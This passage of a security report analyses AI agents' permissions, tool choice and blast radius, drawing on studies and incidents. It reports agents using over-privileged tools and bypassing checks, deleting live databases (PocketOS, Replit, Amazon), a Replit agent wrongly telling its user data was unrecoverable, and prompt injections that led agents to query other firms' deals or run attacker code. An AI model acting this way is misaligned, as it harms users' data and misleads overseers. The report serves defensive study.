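Several agents may also share a service account, an account for software rather than a person. Each agent can then use every permission that any of them needs. If three agents each need 10 different permissions, each gets all 30, and an attacker who takes over the least important agent can do whatever the most important one can. Microsoft warns that sharing a secret key between agents makes accountability harder and slows down cutting off their access. Replacing the key interrupts every agent that uses it. Giving each agent its own account avoids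 these problems, though someone still has to work out which permissions each one needs.

### Tools that hold other people's access

An agent's tools may have credentials that the agent was never meant to use. Parkinson and colleagues treat tool servers as potentially hostile because a server can use the full scope of every credential it holds. A server can also give people its access by accident. In January GitHub announced plans for a tool server that a team could share. Each request would normally carry the token of the person who made it. If a request arrived without one, the server would use a token stored in its settings. If an administrator had stored their own token there, someone with no access to a repository might be able to change its code.

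An agent that keeps tokens from several employees can combine their permissions. Suppose a team's assistant has one token from a salesperson who can read customer records and another from an editor who can publish pages on the company's website. Neither employee could put the customer records on the website alone, but the agent could. Its effective authority is

((*U*₁ ∩ *S*₁) ∪ (*U*₂ ∩ *S*₂) ∪ …) ∩ *T*

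where each numbered pair belongs to one employee and ∪ means that a permission has to be in at least one of the sets. Trimming one employee's account takes a permission away from the agent only if nobody else's token also supplies it.

The permissions an assistant applies can also be out of date. Some assistants check a user's permissions when the user makes a request, while others search a copy of the company's files made earlier. Microsoft notes that when ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini Enterprise work from such copies, they apply the SharePoint permissions from the last update. If a company removes an employee's access to a folder at noon and the last update was at nine, the assistant may keep using that folder to answer the employee's questions until the next update.

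### Old files that everyone can open

An AI assistant can show employees confidential files without exceeding their permissions. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the company's documents, emails and chats. Microsoft says Copilot draws on everything the employee has access to, which may include widely shared files the employee doesn't know about.

Microsoft calls this oversharing and says it is usually accidental. Employees save documents in a folder without checking who can open it, or share them with a large group because that is easier than choosing individuals. SharePoint has a group called "Everyone Except External Users", which Microsoft suggests hiding from employees when they share a file. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* points out that people keep creating files, joining groups and sending links, so clean-ups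 don't last.

A salary spreadsheet in an open folder might go unnoticed for years because nobody knows its name or where to look. Copilot can find it for an employee who asks what the managers earn. The employee always had permission to open the spreadsheet, and only its obscurity had protected it. An attacker who takes over an employee's account can use Copilot to search in the same way.

Oversharing appears to be very common. Varonis' *2025 State of Data Security Report* (2025) examined 1,000 organisations and found that 90% had sensitive files that every employee could reach through Copilot. On average, more than 25,000 sensitive folders were open to all employees. Cyera's *Announcing the Copilot Risk Report* (2026) reports more than 23,000 such files in a typical company. Because a folder can hold many files, Varonis probably found much more exposure, though a few very large organisations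 could have raised its average and the two vendors may define "sensitive" differently. Both vendors sell products that find such files, and their figures are better evidence that oversharing is widespread than of how much there is in any one company.

These studies count what Copilot could reach, whereas Concentric AI's *Data Risk Report* (2025) counts what it accessed. Among the company's customers, Copilot accessed almost three million sensitive records per organisation on average in the first half of 2025. Employees may have needed many of those records for their work, so the figure doesn't show how often Copilot revealed something it shouldn't have.

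### How often agents get powerful access

There is much less evidence about how many agents have an administrator's permissions, or all of an employee's. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* found that in 18% of organisations, Amazon's AI services could take on roles with excess permissions that Tenable rated critical or high. This is a share of organisations, and one such role may be enough to count, so the share of agents with that much access could be far lower or higher. Aman A. writes that most agents in business software have more access than they need, but gives no figure.

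Employees' permissions give a rough estimate of how much access agents receive through delegation. Varonis found that one in ten accounts could export all of a company's Salesforce data, and that 11% of users could grant permissions and install custom applications. If people with full export access were as likely as their colleagues to connect an agent, and neither the token nor the tools narrowed its access, about one in ten agents connected to Salesforce could export everything. The true share would be higher if administrators connect more agents than other people do, and lower if companies choose narrow scopes. If an agent ran on its builder's credentials, more people could use that access, since one administrator might share an agent with hundreds of colleagues.

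## What agents do with access their task does not need

People sometimes use access their jobs don't require, as the hospital employees who read celebrity patients' records did, despite the common claim that people leave such access dormant and AI agents will use it. An agent may use excess access because it picks a more powerful tool than its task needs, makes a mistake, or is under an attacker's direction. There is evidence of all three, but the excess often came from a badly chosen token or the design of a platform rather than from an employee's old permissions.

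### Choosing a more powerful tool

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested how often agents choose a powerful tool when a more limited one would do. They built 544 scenarios in eight fields, including databases, health care and cloud infrastructure. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six simulated tools, any of which can complete the task. Three are narrow, and the other three have more authority than the task needs.

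In one scenario, the agent must record that an employee has a new manager. The narrow tools make the change through the normal personnel system, which checks and logs it. The broad tools write directly to the employee database, bypass the personnel department or update every company directory at once. Two AI models and two human reviewers checked that the narrow tools were sufficient in each scenario, because otherwise an agent would have had a good reason to choose a broad tool.

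The agent had up to five turns. Calls to the narrow tools could fail with temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. Yang and colleagues counted a scenario as over-privileged if the agent used a broad tool before it had tried every narrow one.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rates ranged from 2.6% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Most models were more likely to use administrator rights or bypass a safety check than to affect more people or records than necessary. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, bypassed safety checks in 45.7% of the scenarios that offered the chance, but affected more people or records than necessary in only 13.1%.

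Agents made most of these choices because earlier calls had failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in only five of the 544 scenarios. It switched to a broad tool in 13 more scenarios after trying one narrow tool, and in another 35 after trying two.

A follow-up study, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026), measured the effect of failures directly by running three small models with and without errors. When every tool worked the first time, Qwen3-8B used a broad tool in 8.1% of scenarios. When the first call to each narrow tool failed, it did so in 56.6%. The rate for a larger Qwen model rose from 6.1% to 63.4%, while the rate for Llama-3.1-8B stayed at 12.9%.

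The 30% figure therefore describes agents that keep running into errors. In everyday work most calls succeed. If Qwen3-8B met failures like these in one task out of 20, its overall rate would be

0.95 × 8.1% + 0.05 × 56.6% ≈ 10.5%

Neither team gave people the same choices, so the results don't show that agents use excess access more than employees would. The teams also tested only temporary errors. An agent might behave differently when a system refuses a call because the agent lacks permission, which would happen more often in a company that had just reduced its employees' access.

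### Teaching agents to prefer narrow tools

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to make it choose narrow tools. Yang and colleagues tried one such method, AgentAlign, on two small models. It cut one model's score for harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5%, but that model's over-privileged rate only fell from 68.8% to 62.5%. The other model also became much less harmful, yet its over-privileged rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense because the requests in these scenarios are harmless, so the model has no reason to refuse them.

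Training aimed at the problem worked better. Yang and colleagues trained three small Qwen models on examples of good choices, then rewarded them for finishing tasks with narrow tools and penalised them most for going straight to a broad one. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no loss of general ability. However, the training scenarios followed the same design as the test, so the improvement may be smaller with real tools.

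A company that buys a model usually can't retrain it, but it can change the agent's instructions or its tool descriptions. Yang and colleagues found that an instruction to follow least privilege helped, though less after failures. Parkinson and colleagues compared that instruction with labels showing each tool's type of access (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. They tested eight models on all 544 scenarios.

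The researchers also counted uses of broad tools after an agent had tried all three narrow ones, which the original measure leaves out. In the follow-up, each narrow tool worked on the second call, so the agent never needed a broad one. The two measures differ greatly for some models. Kimi K2.5 had an over-privileged rate of 18.0% on the original measure but used a broad tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios. The table gives the wider measure for the five larger models.

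| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 76.5% | 69.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 73.0% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 71.3% | 67.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

Labels alone mostly delayed the use of broad tools. With labels, Qwen3.5-397B was 19.3 percentage points less likely to use a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones, but 15.1 points more likely to use one afterwards. The instruction did more to prevent broad tool use, probably because it told the agent to retry a failed tool or try others at the same level. With both labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of scenarios without a broad tool, up from 18.8%. DeepSeek-v3.2's rate rose with labels partly because it less often gave up without calling any tool.

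An agent can also score well by not finishing the job. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of scenarios without help. It usually tried each narrow tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Stopping there was safe, but a user would have preferred it to try again.

The privilege information seems to matter, since labels that gave each tool's response time instead didn't reduce over-privileged choices in any of the eight models. The labels don't have to be very accurate. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced 30% of the labels' values with random numbers, the two Qwen models they tested kept most of the improvement. But an attacker who can edit a tool's description can also change its label, and a model can ignore any label. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend labels as a low-effort addition to enforced limits, not a replacement for them.

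### When the agent makes a mistake

The damage from an agent's mistake depends on what the agent can do before anyone checks its work. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes how this changes as coding agents become more autonomous. If an agent only suggests code, a developer can reject a bad suggestion. If it runs commands, a mistake can affect the developer's machine and any connected services. If nobody approves its individual steps, a mistake can reach shared systems before a person sees it.

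People also make mistakes with powerful permissions, but Abdelwahab argues in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that agents are more dangerous because they work faster and may misread the purpose of a task. Agents also tend to keep going after a mistake, whereas a person who notices one stops and asks for help. Abdelwahab works for Railway, a cloud hosting company, and wrote this after an agent deleted a customer's database.

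Of three well-known mistakes by AI agents, only one clearly involved an employee's excess permissions, an outage at Amazon in December 2025. The outage affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending on Amazon's cloud, in one of the company's 39 regions. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, caused the outage when it deleted and recreated the environment it was working on.

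Amazon blamed user error and a misconfigured role, and said the same could have happened with any developer tool. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". According to The Decoder, the Financial Times also reported that Amazon gave AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them, and that the engineer didn't need a second person's approval.

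The two sides disagree about whether to blame the AI, but both accounts involve an engineer with too much access. A narrower role might have prevented the outage. Amazon didn't describe the engineer's task in its statement, so it is hard to tell how much narrower the role could have been. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which would help even when an engineer needs powerful permissions.

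In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. PocketOS's founder described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane). The agent deleted the database using a Railway token it found on the user's machine, much like the saved GitHub tokens described earlier. Someone had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave authority over everything in the account. The agent's task didn't require it to delete anything. According to Abdelwahab, it was trying to fix an unrelated problem.

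In this case the token had too much access, but the person's own permissions may have been appropriate. Somebody at PocketOS has to be able to delete its database, so a review of employees' permissions might have found nothing wrong. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's setup process made it easy to create a token with "more access than the work required". Railway also offered tokens that covered only one project or environment. A token that couldn't reach the live environment would have protected the database, but one limited to the live project might still have let the agent delete it.

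Railway's software made the mistake worse. Customers who deleted a database through its website had 48 hours to cancel, but deletions through the route the agent used took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to that route.

The third mistake happened on Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want. In July 2025, its agent deleted a database of executive contacts belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor. According to an interview quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Lemkin had built the app and its database on Replit and had been working with the agent for nine days.

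The agent needed to change the app and a test copy of its data. It could also change the live database because Replit didn't automatically separate it from the test copy. Lemkin owned the app and was entitled to control its data, so reducing his permissions would not have addressed the problem. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the agent's deletion of the database unacceptable. Replit then introduced automatic separation and a mode in which the agent can plan changes without making them. The agent had told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but he recovered the data himself.

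### How often prompt injection succeeds

An attacker can make an agent do things it would be very unlikely to do by accident. Developers report that prompt injection rarely works against recent models. The figures below are for planted text, also called indirect injection. They come from Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), The Decoder's report on Opus 5, and Digital Applied's summary (2026) of Anthropic's technical report on Fable 5.

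| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test, October 2026 | 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan test, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan test, after 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan test, after 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, with attacks that adapt to the model | 0.41% |
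| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, with attacks that adapt to the model | 2.09% |

The tests differ too much to rank the two companies' models, but Anthropic's results improved considerably from Opus 4.8 to its successors. A low attack success rate can still be a problem because an attacker can easily send another email. If each attempt had a 2.9% chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding within 24 attempts. In practice, a model that resists one message will probably resist similar ones, so the attacker would also need to try different approaches.

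An agent that resists every attack in a test can still be vulnerable to a new one. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of Claude Code, its coding agent, in a mode that replaces requests for the user's approval with automatic checks. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the attacks succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that worked about 60–80% of the time in a small number of trials. The user had asked only for a summary of a web page, but the agent ran the attacker's code.

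The original result was also less reassuring than 720 failed attacks might suggest. The attacks covered only 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times, and testers learn little from repeating one scenario about how the agent would handle a different one. If attacks worked in 4% of scenarios, testers would still see no successes in a sample of 72 about one time in 20.

In November 2026, the security company PromptArmor published a harder test based on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider it tested, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to look for weaknesses.

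Known incidents are less common than one might expect from the tests. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, still ranked prompt injection as the greatest risk to applications built on language models.

### Stolen tokens

Two of the largest known thefts involving AI agents relied on stolen tokens. The first involved Drift, an AI chat agent that companies use for sales and marketing. According to MWE's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, attackers got into the development platform of Drift's owner, Salesloft, between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software. In August they used the tokens to copy data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The Hacker News (2025) reported that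 the theft may have affected more than 700 organisations.

In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the attackers exported customer accounts, sales opportunities, support cases and lists of users. They then searched this data for passwords and keys to other systems, so permission to read a support case could also give them access to those systems.

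A sales agent probably needs some customer accounts and sales opportunities, but whether it needs every support case is less clear. Larsen and colleagues don't say which data Drift required. Customers may have given Drift too much access, but no one has shown that employees' unused permissions contributed. The theft was so large mainly because one company held tokens for hundreds of others. Narrow connections did reduce the damage to email, because the attackers could reach only the accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift.

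An employee's choice mattered more in a breach at Vercel, a company that hosts websites. Context AI's *Security Update* (2026) says at least one Vercel employee used a work account to sign up for the company's AI office suite and chose "Allow All" when the suite asked for permissions. Vercel's settings permitted this. The suite's agents helped people write documents, presentations and spreadsheets, and could take actions in other applications. An attacker later broke into Context AI's systems and apparently stole the employee's token.

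According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and reached settings that customers stored on Vercel. Such settings often include passwords and keys. The attacker decrypted the settings that customers hadn't marked as sensitive.

The office suite can't have needed all the access "Allow All" gave it. A narrower grant, or a company rule against such broad ones, might have stopped the attack early. The employee's own access, which gave the attacker a way into Vercel's systems, may also have been excessive, but Vercel hasn't said whether the employee's job required it.

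### Harm from permissions the task needs

An attacker may not need any excess permissions. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent with permission to read email, which it can use to summarise meeting notes or to collect password-reset links. A company that wants email summaries has to grant this permission, and an activity log would show the agent using it every day.

The security company Reco tested Claude Fable 5 as a sales agent in Salesforce. The user wanted help with a follow-up message to a potential customer. Text planted in that customer's record led the agent to look up another company's deals, even though it had instructions not to follow commands in records. It used a search tool it needed for its normal work.

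The agent had a suitable tool but used it on the wrong record. Limiting the agent to the records of the customer in question would have prevented this, but revoking unused permissions would not have helped, because salespeople regularly use their permission to look up deals.

Reducing an employee's access can limit the harm even when the agent needs the permission involved. Cross describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could expose a user's data without any action by the user. A company couldn't have stopped Copilot from reading emails and files without giving up the product, but less data would have been at risk if employees could open fewer old files.

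## Estimating the damage a compromised agent could do

To find out how much a smaller set of permissions would help, a company has to quantify the damage a compromised agent could do. It can list the agent's permissions, add whatever an attacker could reach from them, and weight each operation by the harm it does. It also has to account for how long an attacker has before someone steps in and how likely an attack is. Companies can do most of the listing from records they already have, but estimating detection times and the chance of an attack involves much more guesswork.

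### Listing what the agent can do

A hypothetical sales operations manager holds 100 permissions and uses 17 of them in 90 days. She connects an agent to her account. Neither its token nor its tools limit the agent's access, so it can use all 100 permissions.

A real list takes more work, because the relevant settings are in several places. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers who had turned off their coding agents' requests for approval and whose machines held credentials for live databases. During debugging, two of the agents deleted tables from those databases. The developers had just created those tables for temporary use, so nobody lost any data, but nothing would have stopped the agents from deleting an important table.

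Neither a list of approval settings nor a list of database credentials would have shown, on its own, that agents could use those credentials unchecked. Salomon and colleagues, who work for a security company, therefore want companies to combine an agent's tools, credentials, network access and controls into one list. They leave out anything that a control reliably blocks, even if one of the agent's tools offers it.

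### Following chains of accounts

Some permissions let their holder take over other accounts. Security engineers draw these links as a graph, in which each point is an account, a machine, a group or a resource. An arrow from one point to another means that whoever controls the first can control the second. An attacker can reach any point at the end of a path of arrows, so the attacker's full reach is

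*R* = *A* ∪ *A*₁ ∪ *A*₂ ∪ …

where *A* is the agent's effective authority and each numbered set is what another account on such a path can do.

A single one of the manager's 83 unused permissions lets her reset other users' passwords, including an administrator's. An attacker who controls her agent can reset that password, log in as the administrator and do anything the administrator can.

In *Heat-ray*, Microsoft researchers Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) measured such chains in an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. They studied what they call identity snowball attacks, in which an attacker takes over one machine, uses the accounts of people logged in there to take over every other machine those people administer, and repeats the process from the new machines. The researchers collected 8.5 days of logins from March 2007 and built a graph with about 352,000 points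 and 4.5 million arrows. They then calculated how far an attacker could get from each of 1,000 randomly chosen machines. From 981 of them, the attacker could reach more than 1,000 others.

Their system, Heat-ray, looks for small sets of arrows whose removal would break the graph into separate pieces. An administrator accepts or rejects each proposal, and the system learns from the answers. Of 1,000 sampled machines, 453 could still start an attack on that scale after one round of changes, and 41 could after ten rounds.

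Dunagan and colleagues credit the first drop to removing administrative rights from groups with thousands of members. That round included only nine such removals, along with changes to 69 automated scripts. Most changes in later rounds restricted where powerful administrators could log in and removed no permissions. With these restrictions, an attacker on an ordinary machine would be less likely to find a powerful account there.

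Simple rules worked much less well than Heat-ray. One rule ranked groups by their number of members multiplied by the number of machines they administered. After the rights of 167 groups chosen this way were removed, a large attack could still start from 503 of the 1,000 machines. Adding a rule that limited accounts to logging in on one machine cut this to 240, still about six times Heat-ray's result. An account or group can have many permissions without being an important link in a chain.

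These are calculations from one organisation's graph nearly 20 years ago, not results of real attacks, but the method is still used. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) describes attack-graph analysis as standard practice in large companies, helped by tools such as BloodHound, which draws the graphs from a company's directory of accounts. *ATAG* (2025) applies the idea to software built from several AI agents, tracing how an attacker could move from an agent that handles outside material to the others.

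### Weighting each operation by harm

The manager's permissions range from reading her own calendar to sending money. The weights below come from *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which bases them on whether an operation can be undone and how far its effects reach.

| Kind of operation | Weight | Held | Used | Weighted reach | Weighted reach in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, affects only the user | 1 | 60 | 12 | 60 | 12 |
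| Reversible, affects others | 3 | 20 | 3 | 60 | 9 |
| Irreversible, affects only the user | 9 | 15 | 1 | 135 | 9 |
| Irreversible, affects others or moves money | 27 | 5 | 1 | 135 | 27 |
| Total | | 100 | 17 | 390 | 57 |

The blast radius is the sum of the weights of everything within reach:

*B* = Σ *w*(*r*), for every *r* in *R*

Without the administrator's account, this comes to 390. The manager's unused permissions make up 333 of that (85%), close to their 83% share of the count.

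If the administrator's account has a weighted reach of 2,000, none of it shared with the manager, the total rises to 2,390. Removing the permission to reset passwords would cut that total by about 84%, while removing only the other 82 unused permissions would cut it by no more than 14%. A company could therefore report that it had removed 82% of an employee's permissions when most of the potential damage remained.

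The weights themselves are a matter of judgement, but for this account the unused share hardly depends on them:

| Weights | Total | In use | Unused share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 100 | 17 | 83% |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 200 | 30 | 85% |
| 1, 3, 9, 27 | 390 | 57 | 85% |
| 1, 10, 100, 1,000 | 6,760 | 1,142 | 83% |

The manager uses between 7% and 20% of each kind of permission, so no set of weights could bring the unused share below 80% or above 93%. A different employee might use all five of the most harmful permissions. By count, 79% of the permissions would then be unused, almost the same as before. But the unused share of the weighted reach would be 58% with weights of 1, 3, 9 and 27, and only 24% with the steepest weights in the table. For an employee who regularly uses the most harmful permissions, the choice of weights largely decides whether removing unused permissions looks worthwhile.

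Other scales put everyday operations near the top. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) scores each resource from 0 to 1. How many people or systems it affects counts for 40% of the score, how hard the damage is to undo for 40%, and how sensitive the data is for 20%. A calendar entry scores 0.14, a customer's personal record 0.72 and a live database 0.88. Sending an email outside the company, which most office workers do every day, scores 0.78, more than the customer record, because nobody can recall the email.

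In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), economists at the US Federal Reserve writing in a personal capacity, object to combining different kinds of harm into a single total. They see no defensible rate for converting an exposed customer record into dollars or into a breach of regulations, and they argue that a fixed weight only hides the value judgement involved. They would keep a separate figure for each kind of harm. A company could then set a firm limit on one kind, such as irreversible payments, that no improvement elsewhere could offset. Separate figures are less useful for choosing between a remedy that better protects data and one that better protects money.

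### Counting records

A permission to read one customer's record can carry the same weight as a permission to read every customer's record. A company can account for the difference by multiplying each permission's weight by the number of records it covers.

Let each of the manager's 100 permissions cover 1,000 records. With each of the 17 she used, she touched 90 records, in line with Oso's finding that workers opened 9% of the records they could. The total is now 390,000, which divides as follows:

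| Part of the total | Weighted records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions she never used | 333,000 | 85.4% |
| Permissions she used, records she didn't touch | 51,870 | 13.3% |
| Permissions she used, records she touched | 5,130 | 1.3% |

Removing her unused permissions would still leave a weighted reach of 57,000, about 11 times what she used. To bring that figure closer to her actual use, the company would have to limit which records she or her agent could open.

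This method treats a leak of 1,000 records as 1,000 times worse than a leak of one. That may overstate the difference, because some costs of a leak, such as the investigation, don't grow in proportion to its size. The method also doesn't suit every operation. For payments, the amount of money matters more than the number of records.

### When an agent passes work to other agents

Agents often hand parts of a task to sub-agents. Muruaga proves that, under certain conditions, taking over a sub-agent can't give an attacker more than taking over the agent that created it.

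In this scheme, a gateway outside the model checks every tool call. Each agent has a set of permitted resources and a budget for harm, and the gateway deducts from the budget before each action. An agent's maximum blast radius is the set of permitted resources whose scores fit within its remaining budget:

*BR* = *R* ∩ {*r* : blast(*r*) ≤ ceiling − amount already spent}

Here *R* is only the agent's own list of permitted resources, without any chains. When an agent creates a sub-agent, the gateway gives it a subset of the parent's resources and a ceiling no higher than the parent's. Whatever the parent has already spent counts against the sub-agent's ceiling, so the sub-agent has no more budget left than the parent. Its blast radius must therefore lie within the parent's.

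The proof fails if a sub-agent doesn't inherit its parent's spending. An agent with a ceiling of 1.0 that has spent 0.5 can no longer touch the live database, which scores 0.88, but a sub-agent it created with a ceiling of 0.9 and nothing spent could. The theorem also allows a sub-agent to be exactly as powerful as its parent, so Muruaga suggests cutting the ceiling to 70% at each step to make the bound shrink.

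If the manager's agent hands a sub-agent 20 permissions of weight 1, an attacker who takes over the sub-agent has a direct reach of 20 instead of 390. But the parent reads the sub-agent's output, which could contain a prompt injection. If the injection works, the attacker also controls the parent and has its full blast radius. In the graph, this adds an arrow from the sub-agent back to its parent, which the theorem leaves out. The theorem also can't cover credentials that a sub-agent finds and uses without going through the gateway.

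### Peak reach and average reach

The manager has standing access, so her agent's reach is the same at every hour of the day. If her permissions came and went, the company could measure either the highest reach over a period or the average:

average reach = (*B*₁ + *B*₂ + … + *B*ₙ) ÷ *n*

where *B*₁ is the reach on the first day and *n* is the number of days.

If the manager could reset passwords on only one day in every 30, her peak reach would still be 2,390, but her average would fall to 457. The average suits an attacker who arrives at a random moment and loses control almost at once. An attacker who can wait will do better. With control for *d* days, the chance that the attack overlaps with the dangerous day is

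(*d* + 1) ÷ 30

up to a maximum of 1. An attacker with five hours has a 4% chance, and one with 15 days has a 53% chance. The highest reach the attacker can expect to have is therefore about 471 in the first case and 1,457 in the second. A short-lived permission gives much less protection when a company is slow to notice intruders.

Dunagan and colleagues faced the same choice with logins, since an attacker can steal an account from a machine only while the account's owner is logged in there. Their main results ignore login times, which assumes that attackers wait as long as necessary. They also tried the assumption most favourable to the defenders, that every login ends immediately and never happens again. Even under that assumption, an attacker starting from a typical machine could take over more than 700 others within a day.

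To calculate an average, a company needs to know when each dangerous combination of access began and ended. Salomon and colleagues recommend recording this period, which they call the exposure window, because a log of individual commands doesn't show it. In their example, the two deletions took only a moment, but the window lasted as long as the agents could both reach live databases and act without approval.

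### How much an attacker can do before anyone notices

An attacker needs time to use each permission. The table below assumes the attacker uses one of the manager's permissions every minute, starting with the most harmful. A minute per permission is slow for software. The figures leave out the administrator's account.

| Time until someone stops the agent | All 100 permissions | Only the 17 she uses |
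|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 27 | 27 |
| 5 minutes | 135 | 45 |
| 20 minutes | 270 | 57 |
| 1 hour | 350 | 57 |
| 5 hours | 390 | 57 |

In the first minute, the unused permissions make no difference, because the attacker can do as much harm with the one dangerous permission the manager uses. After an hour, the unused permissions make the damage six times worse. So the slower a company is to stop an agent, the more it gains from removing unused permissions.

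Most companies appear to need hours or longer to detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* reports an August 2026 survey that Enterprise Management Associates ran for Cequence, a security company. In that survey, 32.2% of respondents said they could do it within minutes. Nearly 55% would need hours and manual steps, 8% would discover the action at a scheduled review, and 4% would know only after it had caused measurable harm. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), a survey paid for by the security company Zenity, 58% said that detection and response took five hours or longer. Within five hours, the attacker in the table would have used every permission the manager has.

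Stopping an agent can take a long time even after someone notices the problem. ISACA (2026), an association of IT auditors and security professionals, polled more than 3,400 people and found that 56% didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. 32% thought they could do it within an hour, and 7% said it would take longer. According to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, only 12% had a documented shutdown process that their organisation tested regularly.

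The true times may be worse, because these are people's opinions of their own organisations. In the Cequence survey, 94% were at least moderately confident that their agents didn't have too much access, yet only 32.7% said they gave agents least-privilege access. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a similar gap in a survey of 1,100 decision-makers: 84% said they could see how AI systems accessed their data and systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent took.

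Attackers are often much faster. TechInformed's *A CISO's guide to the AI agents containment gap* cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike on "breakout time", which is how long criminals take to move beyond the first system they enter. The average was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds. These figures cover criminal intrusions in general, not just those involving agents. At the average speed, an attacker could have moved from the manager's account to the administrator's hours before most companies in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey responded.

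Detection can also help a company repair damage. Nagaraj and Lee express this as

severity = magnitude × (1 − *ψ*)

where *ψ* is the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected. A company that detects 80% of harmful actions in time and can repair 90% of those has a *ψ* of 0.72. But reversible operations account for only 120 of the manager's 390. Repairs would bring that part down to about 34 and the total to about 304, a reduction of 22%.

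Nagaraj and Lee go further and prove that no amount of detection can keep irreversible harm within a strict limit, so a company has to prevent irreversible actions in advance. But they assume that no review can catch an irreversible action before it happens, and most of their conclusion follows from that assumption. In the table, detection prevents irreversible harm when it is fast enough to stop an attacker partway through the list.

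### The chance of a compromise

The expected damage is the damage an attacker could do multiplied by the chance of a successful attack. Nagaraj and Lee calculate the chance that an agent takes at least one harmful action as

*P* = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

where *h* is the chance at each step and *T* is the number of steps. They write that the risk grows faster than the number of steps. By their formula it grows slightly more slowly, because an agent that has already gone wrong once can't raise *P* by doing so again.

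*h* is hard to choose because developers' tests measure how often a planted instruction succeeds, but not how many of the documents an agent reads contain one. If the manager's agent reads 200 outside documents on each of 250 working days, it reads 50,000 a year, and the expected damage depends almost entirely on a guess about how many of them would hijack it. The last row of the table uses the Cequence survey instead, in which nearly 29% of companies said an agent had acted outside its scope and caused measurable harm. If each company had 200 agents with equal risks, the chance for any one agent would be about 0.17%.

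| Basis for the estimate | Chance | Only what she uses (57) | All her permissions (390) | With the administrator's account (2,390) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 document in 100,000 succeeds | 39% | 22 | 153 | 940 |
| 1 document in 1,000,000 succeeds | 4.9% | 2.8 | 19 | 117 |
| Survey of companies | 0.17% | 0.1 | 0.7 | 4.1 |

The estimates in each column differ by a factor of more than 200, but in every row the manager's full set of permissions is about seven times as dangerous as the part she uses. Someone who only wants to compare two sets of permissions can leave out the chance of compromise if it is the same for both. That assumption is reasonable when the remedy is to remove permissions, because doing so doesn't change how likely a model is to obey a planted instruction.

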